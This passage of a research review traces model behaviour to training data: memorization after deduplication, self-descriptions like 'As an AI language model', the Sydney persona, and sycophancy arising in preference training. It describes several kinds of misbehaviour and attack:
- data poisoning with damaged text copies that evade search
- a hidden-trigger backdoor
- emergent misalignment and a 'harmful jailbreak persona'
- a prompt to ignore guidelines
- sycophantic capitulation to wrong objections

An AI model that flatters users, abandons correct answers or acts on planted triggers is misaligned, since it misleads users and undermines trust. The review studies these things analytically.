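| 20 tokens | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 31% | 1.1% |

The shares were similar for models with 774 million and 2.8 billion parameters. After the weakest filter, the new model could still complete two out of five passages that an exact search for the whole passage would no longer find.

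Near-duplicates explain much of this. One of the completed passages quotes the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. The filtered corpus still had a copy without the comma after "prosecutions" and another with an ellipsis in place of "speedy and public". Other passages came from templates, such as genealogy pages that are identical except for the surname. Liu and colleagues searched for near-duplicates of only six passages because the search was so slow, but they found some for all six.

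The passages that survived the strictest filter were mostly predictable sequences, such as the alphabet, the ten times table and abbreviations of US states in alphabetical order. One was a list of presidents with their terms of office, which the model could have put together from shorter pieces. As the filters became stricter, GPT-2 XL, an older model trained on different data, could also complete a growing share of the surviving passages. Liu and colleagues found no creative writing among them. They did not test models larger than 2.8 billion parameters, and a more capable model may reconstruct more.

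A second experiment shows how far apart the training text and the output can be. The researchers chose three recent texts of about 250 tokens each, including part of a *New York Times* article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. For each text they made up to 2,000 damaged copies, which they used to fine-tune existing models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. They damaged the copies in different ways:

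- Replacing about half of the tokens with random ones still allowed even the smallest model to learn the original text word for word.
- Switching letters at random between upper and lower case also worked well, although it gives the text almost entirely different tokens.
- Showing only short chunks, surrounded by random tokens, mostly failed. With chunks of 100 tokens, some of the models succeeded.

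Larger models generally did better. Nobody would come across thousands of damaged copies of one article by accident, and Liu and colleagues did not get the same result with natural data. The experiment is more relevant to sabotage, because someone who wanted a model to learn a harmful text could add damaged copies to its training data, and a search for the text would find nothing.

Training data can also influence an output that resembles none of it, because models can pick up some traits from text that never mentions them.

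### Counting near-copies as matches

Cooper and colleagues object to treating the removed passages as unseen text. They argue that a model that trained on a near-copy has seen the content, so a correct completion shows memorization. In their definition, a passage s belongs to the training data if

d(y, s) ≤ ε for at least one training passage y of the same length

where d is a measure of difference, such as the number of tokens one would have to change, and ε is the tolerance. With ε = 0 the definition requires an exact copy.

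The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Liu and colleagues also count many of the completed passages as members of the training data under a different definition. Cooper and colleagues mainly reject the inference that reproducing a long text is poor evidence of having trained on it, and their results with 50-token continuations support that objection. Both papers imply that the lack of an exact match is poor evidence that a text is original.

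It is hard to choose a tolerance for the looser definition. Five tokens in 50, which Cooper and colleagues use in one experiment, would cover a missing comma. It may not cover a template with a long title filled in twice, even if the model clearly learned from the template. A much larger tolerance would start to include passages that share only a topic. No tolerance helps with the ten times table, because a model can continue it without having seen that particular page.

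An exact index can find near-copies if only a few tokens have changed. If a copy of a 50-token passage has at most five changed tokens, the changes split the remaining 45 or more tokens into at most six runs, so the longest run has at least eight tokens. A researcher can search for each of the 43 eight-token runs in the passage and compare the text around every match with the original. Infini-gram can run these 43 searches in less than a second, but common phrases will also match many unrelated texts. With 20 changes, the guaranteed run shrinks to two tokens and the method is useless. Soft matching tolerates some changes of wording, but a 50-token passage is too long a query for SoftMatcha 2.

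A recent publication date doesn't prove that text is new to a model either. When Cooper and colleagues used Suzanne Collins's 2025 novel *Sunrise on the Reaping* as unseen text for Llama 3.1, they had to remove its quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

### Tokens, formatting and incomplete indexes

A token-based index can miss a phrase that is in the corpus. It finds the phrase only if the query and the corpus split it into the same tokens, and the split can depend on the surrounding text. For this reason, Cooper and colleagues compared characters instead of tokens in the repetition test.

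Token searches can also produce false matches. For example, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) notes that OLMo 2's tokenizer splits 2002 into "200" and "2". A raw token count for "In 200" would therefore include every "In 2002".

Formatting causes similar problems. A transcript may leave out punctuation, and a web page may put a line break or a table border in the middle of a sentence. OLMoTrace ends every match at a period, so a copied paragraph of 12-token sentences produces no match that reaches 16 tokens, the length at which a match becomes suspicious. An abbreviation like "U.S." could also end a match early. Users should check whether neighboring highlights appear in the same document in the same order.

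Finally, the index may cover only part of what the model trained on. If it contains a random fraction f of the documents, and c documents contain the phrase, the chance that the index has none of them is

(1 − f)ᶜ

If an index covers a random tenth of the training documents, a search has a 35% chance of missing a phrase that occurs in ten training documents and a 73% chance of missing one that occurs in three. Gaps in real indexes are worse because they aren't random. For example, a search of DCLM alone misses all of OLMo 2's practice dialogues.

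### What counts over a whole corpus can explain

Counts over a whole corpus avoid some of these problems, because a few missed copies hardly change a total of many thousands. These counts can't trace a response to a specific document, but they may explain a general pattern in a model's behavior.

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, used word frequencies to predict which corpus would produce the best benchmark scores. Their measure is the unigram cross-entropy:

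UCE = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

Q(w) is the share of a benchmark's words that are the word w, and P(w) is the same share for the corpus. Suppose half of a benchmark's words are "the" and half are "atom". "The" makes up 5% of the words in each of two corpora, but "atom" makes up 0.01% of the first and 0.04% of the second. The first corpus scores 8.8 bits and the second scores 7.8, so the second is closer to the benchmark.

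Kim and colleagues trained models with 3.36 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens from C4, DCLM or FineWeb-Edu. On all eight benchmarks they plotted, the corpora with lower cross-entropy produced higher accuracy. A ranking of three corpora has a one in six chance of being right by luck, and the eight results are not independent because the same corpora tend to do well across benchmarks. Kim and colleagues call the result associational, because the corpora also differ in quality and genre.

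They therefore changed the word frequencies within one corpus. They ranked the documents in DCLM by how much each one raised or lowered the cross-entropy with seven benchmarks, then kept the best 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%. They trained new models with 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens from each selection. Accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose by about 14 percentage points for each bit that cross-entropy fell, while accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no consistent trend.

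This is good evidence that selecting documents this way helps, but weaker evidence that word frequencies are the reason. A filter that favors "atom" will select documents about physics, which also contain facts and explanations. The measure also failed to rank corpora correctly on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English.

Copies of the test questions could also have raised the scores. Kim and colleagues searched samples of the corpora for runs of 13 words from the benchmarks. For nine of the 12 benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the items matched in any sample, but 11% of the items in the reading test BoolQ matched in FineWeb-Edu. After they removed the matching documents from DCLM and trained again, 3.4 points of a 4.1-point gain remained. This rules out long exact copies as the main cause. However, such a search misses reworded questions, as the passages that models completed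 after filtering illustrate, and a filter that looks for a benchmark's vocabulary might select those questions.

Van Adrichem and colleagues compared counts with the year a model seems to treat as the present. They gave models prompts like "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of past verbs, such as "was", with those of present and future verbs, such as "is" and "will". A model's implied current year is the first year for which the past tense is less likely.

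They then calculated the same year from OLMo 2's pretraining data in two ways. One counted only exact phrases, such as "In 1960 there was", and the other counted any sentence that contained both a year and one of the verbs. Some web text runs for hundreds of words without punctuation, so they split sentences longer than 20 words to avoid linking unrelated years and verbs.

| | After the first stage of pretraining | After the second stage |
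| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Exact-phrase count | 2020 | 2024 |
| Same-sentence count | 2017 | 2023 |

The models and both counts moved to a later year when the training data changed, which makes a coincidence less likely. However, the counts covered only part of each stage, and they differ by three years for the first stage. Using only the same-sentence count would have given a much poorer fit.

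The same counts would not have predicted which year the models give when asked for the current year. In the pretraining data, the most common year in phrases like "In 2008" was 2008 for the first stage and 2010 for the second. The base models' answers varied by prompt, with averages between 2011 and 2016. After training on example dialogues, the first step of post-training, both models consistently answered 2023, which was also the most common year in those dialogues.

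Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the cause of the stated year directly. They repeated this step for the 1B model without examples containing numbers of 1,000 or more, and the model output 2021 instead of 2023. They also trained eight versions on dialogues with every four-digit number shifted by a fixed amount. Each version output a year within one year of its target, even when the target was 1988 or 2223. The version that output 2223 still switched tense at 2022.

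## Where AI self-descriptions come from

When asked the year, an OLMo 2 model gives an answer that comes from its practice dialogues, although its verb tenses follow the pretraining text. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) used the same approach to study how models describe themselves, including the sentence "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings". She counted such phrases in the training text and tested models at many points in their training to find out when the models began using them.

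### Forty test items and four bodies of text

Šekrst chose two model families with published checkpoints. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which predates the spread of chatbot transcripts. OLMo 2 is more recent, and Ai2 released a separate version after each step of post-training. Šekrst tested 34 checkpoints of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model and 32 of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2. She then tested the OLMo model after each of three stages: supervised fine-tuning (training on example dialogues), preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and a final round of reinforcement learning.

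Šekrst settled on forty test items before the first full run. Twelve measure the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. One of these compares six words that could follow "As an AI language model, I don't have": feelings, emotions, opinions, access, hands and data. Ten items are questions such as "Are you conscious?", each placed in five settings, including a plain question, a story about a chatbot and a prompt that begins by stating the model has no inner life. Each checkpoint generates 25 continuations for every combination of question and setting, or 1,250 texts in total. Another ten items compare the probabilities of sentences like "I feel anxious today" and "You feel anxious today". The last eight are chat prompts, which Šekrst used only after post-training.

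She used infini-gram to count phrases in two pretraining corpora, the Pile and Dolma v1.7, which stood in for OLMo 2's own corpus. She searched the post-training data directly, both the instruction data (example dialogues) and the preference data. For each phrase, she added up the counts for versions with capital or small letters and straight or curly apostrophes. The most common spelling of "I don't have feelings" accounts for only 4,114 of the phrase's 7,667 occurrences in Dolma, so counting it alone would miss nearly half.

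### Rates and raw counts

These are the rates per billion tokens:

| Phrase | Pile | Dolma v1.7 | Instruction data | Preference data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| as an AI language model | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| as an AI, I | 0.02 | 0.09 | 6,837 | 2,750 |
| I am an AI | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| I don't have feelings | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |
| I don't have access | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |

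The phrase "as an AI language model" is about 9,400 times as frequent in the instruction data as in Dolma, which suggests that it barely exists on the web. The raw counts give a different impression:

| Phrase | Pile | Dolma v1.7 | Instruction data | Preference data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| as an AI language model | 0 | 742 | 1,737 | 2,591 |
| as an AI, I | 8 | 229 | 4,458 | 1,452 |
| I am an AI | 95 | 1,795 | 331 | 400 |
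| I don't have feelings | 903 | 7,667 | 114 | 107 |
| I don't have access | 27,684 | 259,900 | 475 | 786 |

The instruction data has only 2.3 times as many copies of "as an AI language model" as Dolma. The rest of the difference in rates comes from Dolma being about 4,000 times as large. Dolma has 67 times as many copies of "I don't have feelings" as the instruction data, but the phrase's rate is 59 times as high in the instruction data.

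A raw count helps show whether a model could have learned a phrase, and 742 copies are probably enough for one of five tokens. The rate is a better guide to whether the model will use the phrase regularly. In Dolma, "as an AI language model" appears about once every 3.5 billion tokens, and the text in between trains the model on other continuations. In the instruction data, the phrase appears once every 375,000 tokens, and there is little later training to dilute the effect. Even so, at most one dialogue in 500 in that data contains it. These dialogues can have a large effect if they are concentrated among questions about feelings and opinions, as seems likely.

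Neither measure accounts for who is speaking. Many of the people who wrote "I don't have feelings" presumably meant romantic feelings for a particular person. Dolma also contains "I cannot feel" about 35,000 times, and some of those sentences must be about physical numbness.

### The jump after fine-tuning

Before post-training, the OLMo model gave "feelings" a probability of 0.0013 and "access" a probability of 0.963 as the continuation of "As an AI language model, I don't have". (Šekrst scaled the probabilities of the six candidates to add up to 1.) This is roughly what one would expect from ordinary English, since "I don't have access" is 34 times as common in Dolma as "I don't have feelings". Supervised fine-tuning then raised the probability of "feelings" to 0.246, about 190 times its earlier value.

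| | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization | Released model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of "feelings" | 0.0013 | 0.246 | 0.231 | 0.213 |
| Probability of "access" | 0.963 | 0.242 | 0.205 | 0.247 |
| Continuations that speak as an AI | 1.8% | 31.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% |
| Affirmative answers to plain questions | 30.0% | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% |

Preference optimization hardly changed the wording, but it cut the number of affirmative answers to questions like "Are you conscious?" from 63 to 31 out of 250. Šekrst concludes that supervised fine-tuning taught the model what to say and preference optimization enforced it. The claim about preference optimization relies on a program that labeled answers by looking for words such as "yes" and "I do not". The base model's 30% is hard to interpret because any text may contain those words, but the drop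 after preference optimization is too large to be chance. The high rate of the phrase in the preference data is weaker evidence, since Šekrst counted the rejected answers along with the preferred ones.

The counts of short phrases in the tables do not fully explain the new probabilities either. "I don't have access" is still four times as common as "I don't have feelings" in the instruction data, yet the fine-tuned model assigns the two endings equal probability. The opening words probably explain the discrepancy, but Šekrst did not count the whole string "As an AI language model, I don't have". The public infini-gram service indexes the complete training data of OLMo 2 32B Instruct, including post-training data, so one query would list the words that follow the string and how often each occurs.

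### Text about a talking machine and text written as one

Šekrst attributes the jump to practice dialogues being written in the machine's own voice, whereas pretraining text mostly depicts talking machines. A model can learn from a novel how a robot speaks without learning to answer questions as a robot.

The OLMo base model mentioned a chatbot or other AI in the third person in 29% of its continuations. It wrote as an AI in the first person only 765 times in 40,000 continuations, and 74% of those cases occurred when it had to continue a story about a chatbot. The ratio of continuations with a first-person AI statement to those with a third-person mention was 0.058 at the end of pretraining and 1.95 in the released model.

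Šekrst also looked for this difference in the training text by counting phrases such as "the chatbot said" and "the AI responded". They occur 1,415 times in Dolma and once in the two post-training datasets together. As she recognizes, the single occurrence proves nothing. At Dolma's rate, datasets that small would be expected to contain fewer than one. "I am an AI" occurs 1,795 times in Dolma, so the web has plenty of first-person statements too, though many may be lines of dialogue in stories.

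A test of the chat format supports her explanation better. Practice dialogues contain markers that show whose turn it is. When Šekrst left out these markers, the share of continuations that spoke as an AI fell from 31–34% to 5–7%. The model had evidently learned to talk this way mainly when it was the assistant's turn. Text without markers is unusual input for a chat model, which may account for part of the drop. This problem doesn't affect the jump for "feelings", which Šekrst measured without the markers at every stage.

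Some of the released model's self-descriptions still appear to come from pretraining. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts, with walks by the river and birdsong in the morning. It had presumably learned to write diaries from human ones. When asked directly whether it was conscious, it answered no in 23 of 25 attempts, but when told to ignore its guidelines, it answered yes in 19 of 25. Šekrst argues that neither answer is evidence about the model's inner life, because training accounts for the wording and the answer changes with the prompt. She accepts that even a complete history of the wording would not rule out that something else contributed.

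### The prediction that failed

The OLMo base model did not learn the phrase from the web, although Šekrst had expected it to because Dolma, unlike the Pile, contains chatbot transcripts. The probability of "feelings" stayed between 0.0006 and 0.02 from the first billion tokens to the four trillionth, and ended at 0.0013, compared with 0.0048 in Pythia. She concludes that a model learns a phrase as a self-description only when the phrase is dense in the corpus and in the assistant's voice.

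However, OLMo 2 trained on very little of Dolma. Of the model's 3.90 trillion pretraining tokens, 3.71 trillion came from DCLM-Baseline (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). The mistake is easy to make because the Allen Institute for AI's model card, *OLMo 2 0425 1B SFT* (2025), describes OLMo models as trained on Dolma. Šekrst does warn that Dolma is a stand-in and that the OLMo rates are approximate.

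The substitution affects more than the accuracy of the rates. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced the DCLM corpora, says they use Common Crawl pages from 2013 to 2022 and leave out later years to avoid large amounts of text written by language models. ChatGPT was released on November 30, 2022, so OLMo 2's pretraining data probably contained very few ChatGPT transcripts. That would also fit the earlier finding that, after the first stage of pretraining, the 1B model used verb tenses as if the present were 2021.

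If the transcripts were missing, the flat curve does not show that a model can train on them without learning the phrase. The prediction has not really been tested, and a fair test would need a base model trained on web pages from 2023 or later. The finding about fine-tuning still holds, because the less the phrase occurred in pretraining, the more of the change must come from the later stages.

Šekrst's count for Dolma would be easy to replace, because the infini-gram service also has an index of OLMo-mix-1124, the actual pretraining mix.

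### Who wrote the practice dialogues

Šekrst treats every sentence in the instruction data as somebody's decision, unlike the sentences in a web crawl, but this is true of only some of the data. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes the mixture on which OLMo 2's instruction data is based. The mixture includes 240 examples with handwritten answers, but also 100,000 conversations between real users and GPT-4, and other material that language models generated.

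Even if each handwritten answer contained "as an AI language model" once, they would account for only 14% of the 1,737 copies. Most of the rest probably came from other companies' chatbots, which had learned the phrase in their own post-training. Lambert and colleagues filtered out responses that named particular models or developers, but such a filter would miss this phrase because it names neither.

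Ai2 regarded the phrase "As an AI language model" as a defect. Walsh and colleagues removed practice dialogues that mentioned a date cutoff, partly because such dialogues were associated with answers that began with the phrase. The 1B model that Šekrst tested was trained on the cleaned data but still opened its denials this way. It is unclear whether her count of 1,737 is for the cleaned data or the original mixture, which may contain more copies.

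Knowing the training stage at which a model learned a phrase therefore may not reveal where the phrase originated. The evidence suggests that OLMo learned this phrase in post-training. The phrase may have reached Ai2 through several other models, but counts in OLMo's data cannot show whether it did.

### Counts that did not predict behavior

If the frequency of a phrase determined how a model describes itself, the model's behavior should change more on items whose frequency changed more. Šekrst checked this with her pairs of sentences about the self and others. In Dolma, the first-person versions, such as "I suffer", are on average about five times as common as versions about others, such as "Dogs suffer". In the instruction data they are only about twice as common. The model changed in the same direction, assigning slightly higher probability to the first-person sentences than to the others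 before fine-tuning and slightly lower probability afterwards.

The agreement disappeared when Šekrst compared individual items. Across the seven of ten pairs that had usable counts in the instruction data, the correlation between the change in frequency and the change in the model was r = −0.38. A frequency explanation predicts a positive correlation. "I suffer" became more than ten times rarer relative to "Dogs suffer", but the model shifted toward "I suffer". With seven pairs, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.75 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the result does not refute the frequency explanation, although the study has no item-by-item evidence for it. Šekrst draws no conclusion from the test.

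The study also involved no retraining. Supervised fine-tuning changed the model's self-descriptions, but it introduced hundreds of thousands of dialogues and a new format at the same time. Testing whether the copies of "as an AI language model" mattered would require removing them and repeating the fine-tuning. This is feasible, since van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the same step on the same 1B model to study dates. A separate run that removed other denials, such as "I'm just a computer program, so I don't have feelings" from the model card's sample conversation, would also be informative.

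The largest model in the study has 1.4 billion parameters, and Šekrst does not claim that her results hold for the much larger assistants most people use. Some indirect evidence suggests that large models also repeat generic descriptions. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports nine evaluations in which models' descriptions of their own behavior mostly described AI assistants in general, and the most advanced models were not detectably different. One would expect this if models learn to describe themselves from text about assistants in general, but the evaluations did not trace the descriptions to any training text.

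### Sydney, a character that may have spread through the web

In early 2023, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which sometimes called itself Sydney, became famous for its emotional and confrontational conversations. Microsoft changed the system within weeks, but transcripts and commentary had already spread through social networks, blogs and newspapers. Milička and Bednářová (2026) argue in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* that later models learned the character from these texts and can now imitate it.

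Twelve models were asked for fairy tales about pairs of animals, with hidden messages about subjects such as the relationship between humans and AI. Each model wrote under three conditions: with no instructions about its character, with the original Bing instructions, and with only the sentence "You are Sydney." Six subjects and 21 pairs of animals gave 4,536 texts across all models and conditions, including a few refusals.

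The three-word instruction contains no description of Sydney, so any resemblance to the original must come from what the model already knows. Milička and Bednářová note that the original chatbot often repeated nearly identical phrases in a row, probably because of a technical fault in how Bing generated text. Claude 4.5 Sonnet has no such fault, but as Sydney it wrote a fable in which a turtle and a hedgehog confess their weaknesses in matching series of short sentences.

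One passage is weak evidence, since repetition is common in fairy tales and the model might have written something similar under its own name. The collection would allow a better test because it includes fables from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose variants powered the original Sydney, and from models trained after Sydney became famous. If the character spread through web text, "You are Sydney" should change the newer models' fables much more than the older models'. Milička and Bednářová leave such comparisons to other researchers.

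They also did not search any training corpus for Sydney's texts, and outsiders could not do so for most of the 12 models. Such a search would be possible with fully open models. The Bing instructions contain distinctive sentences that an exact search would find easily in a corpus with pages from 2023. OLMo 2 could serve as a control, because nearly all of its web text predates Sydney. When given the name, a model trained on the transcripts should be able to play the character, while OLMo 2 should have to make up a character.

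If Sydney did spread this way, it would be consistent with Šekrst's distinction. The models would have learned from web text a character they can play on request, while post-training would have determined their default persona. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet received the full Bing instructions, it first identified itself as Claude, then wrote the fable.

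## Sycophancy and other traits that no phrase identifies

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. An index can count phrases associated with it, such as "you're absolutely right", as easily as "As an AI language model", but the counts don't identify sycophancy. "You're absolutely right" is accurate when a user has corrected a real mistake, and an assistant can be sycophantic without the phrase if it gives up a correct answer because the user objected and writes only "The answer is B."

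Researchers therefore measure sycophancy by judging what the assistant does. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of one such test, in which a classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. None of these criteria is a phrase that can be searched for. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, with higher rates in those about relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%).

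### Counting agreement in the training data

Nobody seems to have published counts of "you're absolutely right" or similar phrases across the stages of training. A useful comparison would give separate rates for pretraining text, practice dialogues, and the chosen (better) and rejected (worse) answers in preference data. Preference optimization makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones, so if a phrase occurs 400 times in chosen answers and 200 times in rejected ones, the training probably encourages it. If the counts are reversed, the training probably discourages it. A search of all the answers together would find 600 matches in both cases. Someone would also have to read a sample of the conversations to see how often the user was right.

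The closest published comparison scores agreement instead of counting phrases. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade answers from three human-preference datasets. The seven-step scale ran from strong challenge to explicit validation. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

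Results differ between the datasets in the cases that matter most, when the user is wrong. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in favor of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. Human raters' preference for agreement may explain some sycophancy, but that preference depends on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge.

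### Tracing a direction instead of a response

Influence functions start from one particular response, but a model can flatter someone in many ways. The response also contains much that is unrelated to the trait. In one example from *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on extreme opinions answered a question about revenge by recommending an illegal weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions linked this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

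Concept Influence traces the trait itself. While a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, and a trait often corresponds to a direction in these numbers. Call the direction v and the activations for a response a(x). The strength of the trait in the response is then v · a(x). In the influence formula, −qᵀ H⁻¹ g, Concept Influence replaces q, the gradient of the response's log-probability, with c, the gradient of v · a(x):

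Concept Influence = −cᵀ H⁻¹ g

The training example's gradient g and the curvature H stay the same. The score now estimates how much the trait would strengthen if the example were given extra weight, instead of how much the probability of one string of words would rise.

Kowal and colleagues also tested two shortcuts that need no gradients:

vector filter = v · a(training answer)

projection difference = v · (a(training answer) − a(model's own answer))

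Suppose one training answer scores 6 on the sycophancy direction and the model's own answer to the same prompt scores 5, while another training answer scores 4 and the model's own answer scores 1. The vector filter ranks the first training answer higher. The projection difference subtracts the model's own score, which leaves 1 and 3, so it ranks the second higher. This makes sense because training on the second answer would change the model more. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with the projection difference and about 1,170 with either kind of influence function, not counting the time to estimate the curvature.

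To compare the methods, Kowal and colleagues used emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad examples from one narrow field starts to misbehave in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, one each of extreme opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice and faulty math solutions. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. They then removed the examples that each method ranked highest, trained again and had a judge model score the result.

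For a trait that Kowal and colleagues call "evil", removing examples chosen by Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. For sycophancy, Concept Influence and the projection difference both beat ordinary influence functions on all four, and the projection difference was best on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suspect that subtracting Qwen's own answers helped because the model was already somewhat sycophantic. The vector filter was less dependable and sometimes completely failed to identify the faulty math solutions that made a model more evil.

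They also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning on all of it raised a model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on the safest 5%, as ranked by the vector filter, gave a score of 0.8 and the same conversational ability.

All of these experiments traced fine-tuning data, so they do not show that the method could find the origin of a trait among billions of pretraining documents. Kowal and colleagues chose the "evil" and sycophancy traits in advance, but a test on a very small model suggests that researchers do not always need to know what trait they are looking for. They fine-tuned the model to give malicious responses whenever the input contained a hidden trigger, then looked for new features without using any information about the trigger or the behavior. The features they found reliably identified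 the training examples responsible.

### Bad examples with unequal effects

In the datasets that were half harmless, a good classifier of harmful text could find many of the examples responsible for the behavior. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, ruled this out by using datasets in which every example was bad. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, after which 45% of its answers to a broad set of test questions were misaligned. They then tried different methods of choosing a fifth of the examples to remove, and trained the model 12 times for each method.

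| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 45% |
| Random fifth | about 45% |
| Highest influence scores | about 40% |
| Lowest influence scores | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to the classifier WildGuard | about 45% |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The influence scores captured a real difference between examples that all look like bad advice. To identify it, Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, confidence and the vulnerability of the person asking. The influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlation was only moderate. Choosing examples by these ratings also changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence. No single rated property explains the scores, though some combination of properties might.

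The ranking also depended on the model. Influence scores from two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. So even a perfect description of the dangerous examples for one model could be inaccurate for another.

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that a model learns to represent bad characters in pretraining, and fine-tuning then strengthens those representations. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the web pages from which models learn these characters. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many features, to find features that grew stronger in misaligned models. Artificially strengthening one of them, a "harmful jailbreak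 persona", made 62% of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned.

Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web documents from a Dolma 3 mix by how strongly they activated such features. The documents near the top included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of abuse and domination, and, for some features, sarcastic writing on many subjects. A phrase search would have trouble finding the sarcastic documents because they share a tone but not a vocabulary.

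However, training on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned. When the researchers turned them into answers with the original content and tone, no model gave more than 4.6% misaligned answers, and the model that reached this figure was incoherent 32% of the time. When GPT-4o mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, the rate for Gemma 3 27B rose to 10.4%, with much less incoherence. The rate was 4.0% with questions and answers based on random documents. Both the subject and the form of the text therefore mattered. The models' pretraining data is secret, so nobody knows whether it included these documents. Fine-tuning a finished model is also a weaker test than filtering pretraining data, which Tice and colleagues did.

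### Sycophancy from neutral answers

These methods all assume that some examples carry much more of the trait than others. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a case where this assumption fails. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Olmo 3 7B could answer correctly, then objected with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after preference optimization.

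The preference data contains 260,000 pairs of answers. A scan for text patterns found only 11 pairs in which the user corrected a fact, and the assistant never wrongly gave in. A judge model found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When just one answer in a pair accepted a false premise, it was chosen only 10.6% of the time. Based on these figures, one would expect training on this data to make a model slightly less sycophantic.

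The explanation seems to lie in who wrote the answers. In nearly half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one. On the same test, the large model gave in 22.5 times as often as the small one. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers and found that

ln(sycophancy rate of chosen writer / sycophancy rate of rejected writer)

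accounted for 76% of the variation in the new models' sycophancy. With Qwen3-32B as the chosen writer and Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected one, the trained model gave in 35% of the time. With the labels swapped, it gave in 0.6% of the time.

Swapping the labels doesn't change any words, so every n-gram occurs as often in the dataset as before. No count over the whole dataset could predict which of the two models would be sycophantic. Separate counts for chosen and rejected answers could differ, but nobody has found a phrase that accounts for the effect.

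Attribution scores did not help either. Blank and colleagues scored each pair by comparing its activations with the change that preference optimization had made to the model. Other researchers had used this method to remove 30,000 examples, which reduced a different unwanted behavior by 63%, but here removing 60,000 had little effect. Training on a random 75,000 examples produced the full level of sycophancy, so the signal must be spread thinly over much of the data.

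It is less certain that the new models learned sycophancy specifically. Larger models tend to be both more capable and more sycophantic, so the writers in each pair differed in many ways. The new models may have picked up a set of habits common to large models, including giving in to the user.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion about the same model in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They argue that most sycophancy comes from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and that preference optimization adds little.

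| Test of Olmo 3 7B | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization | Final model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives in to a short objection (Blank and colleagues) | not tested | 12% | 32% | about the same |
| Gives in to a series of stronger objections (Yang and colleagues) | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Sides with the user's opinions (Yang and colleagues) | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
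| Flatters or spares the user when giving advice (Yang and colleagues) | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |

The tests measure different things. Yang and colleagues escalated their objections to arguments and citations, which persuaded the fine-tuned model most of the time even before preference optimization. That training may mainly have taught the model to also give in to objections without any support.

The two studies agree that another model, Tülu 3 8B, became slightly less likely to abandon correct answers after preference optimization. The answers in its preference data came from a wide range of models. When Blank and colleagues replaced them with answers from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. The effect of preference optimization on sycophancy thus depends on the answers used.

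Yang and colleagues also scored the training data along a sycophancy direction, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model family were practice dialogues. This is weak evidence about preference data, because preference optimization learns from the difference between two answers, not their average. But the chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families. The top datasets also contained many named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly reflect a friendly tone.

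### Preferences passed on through numbers

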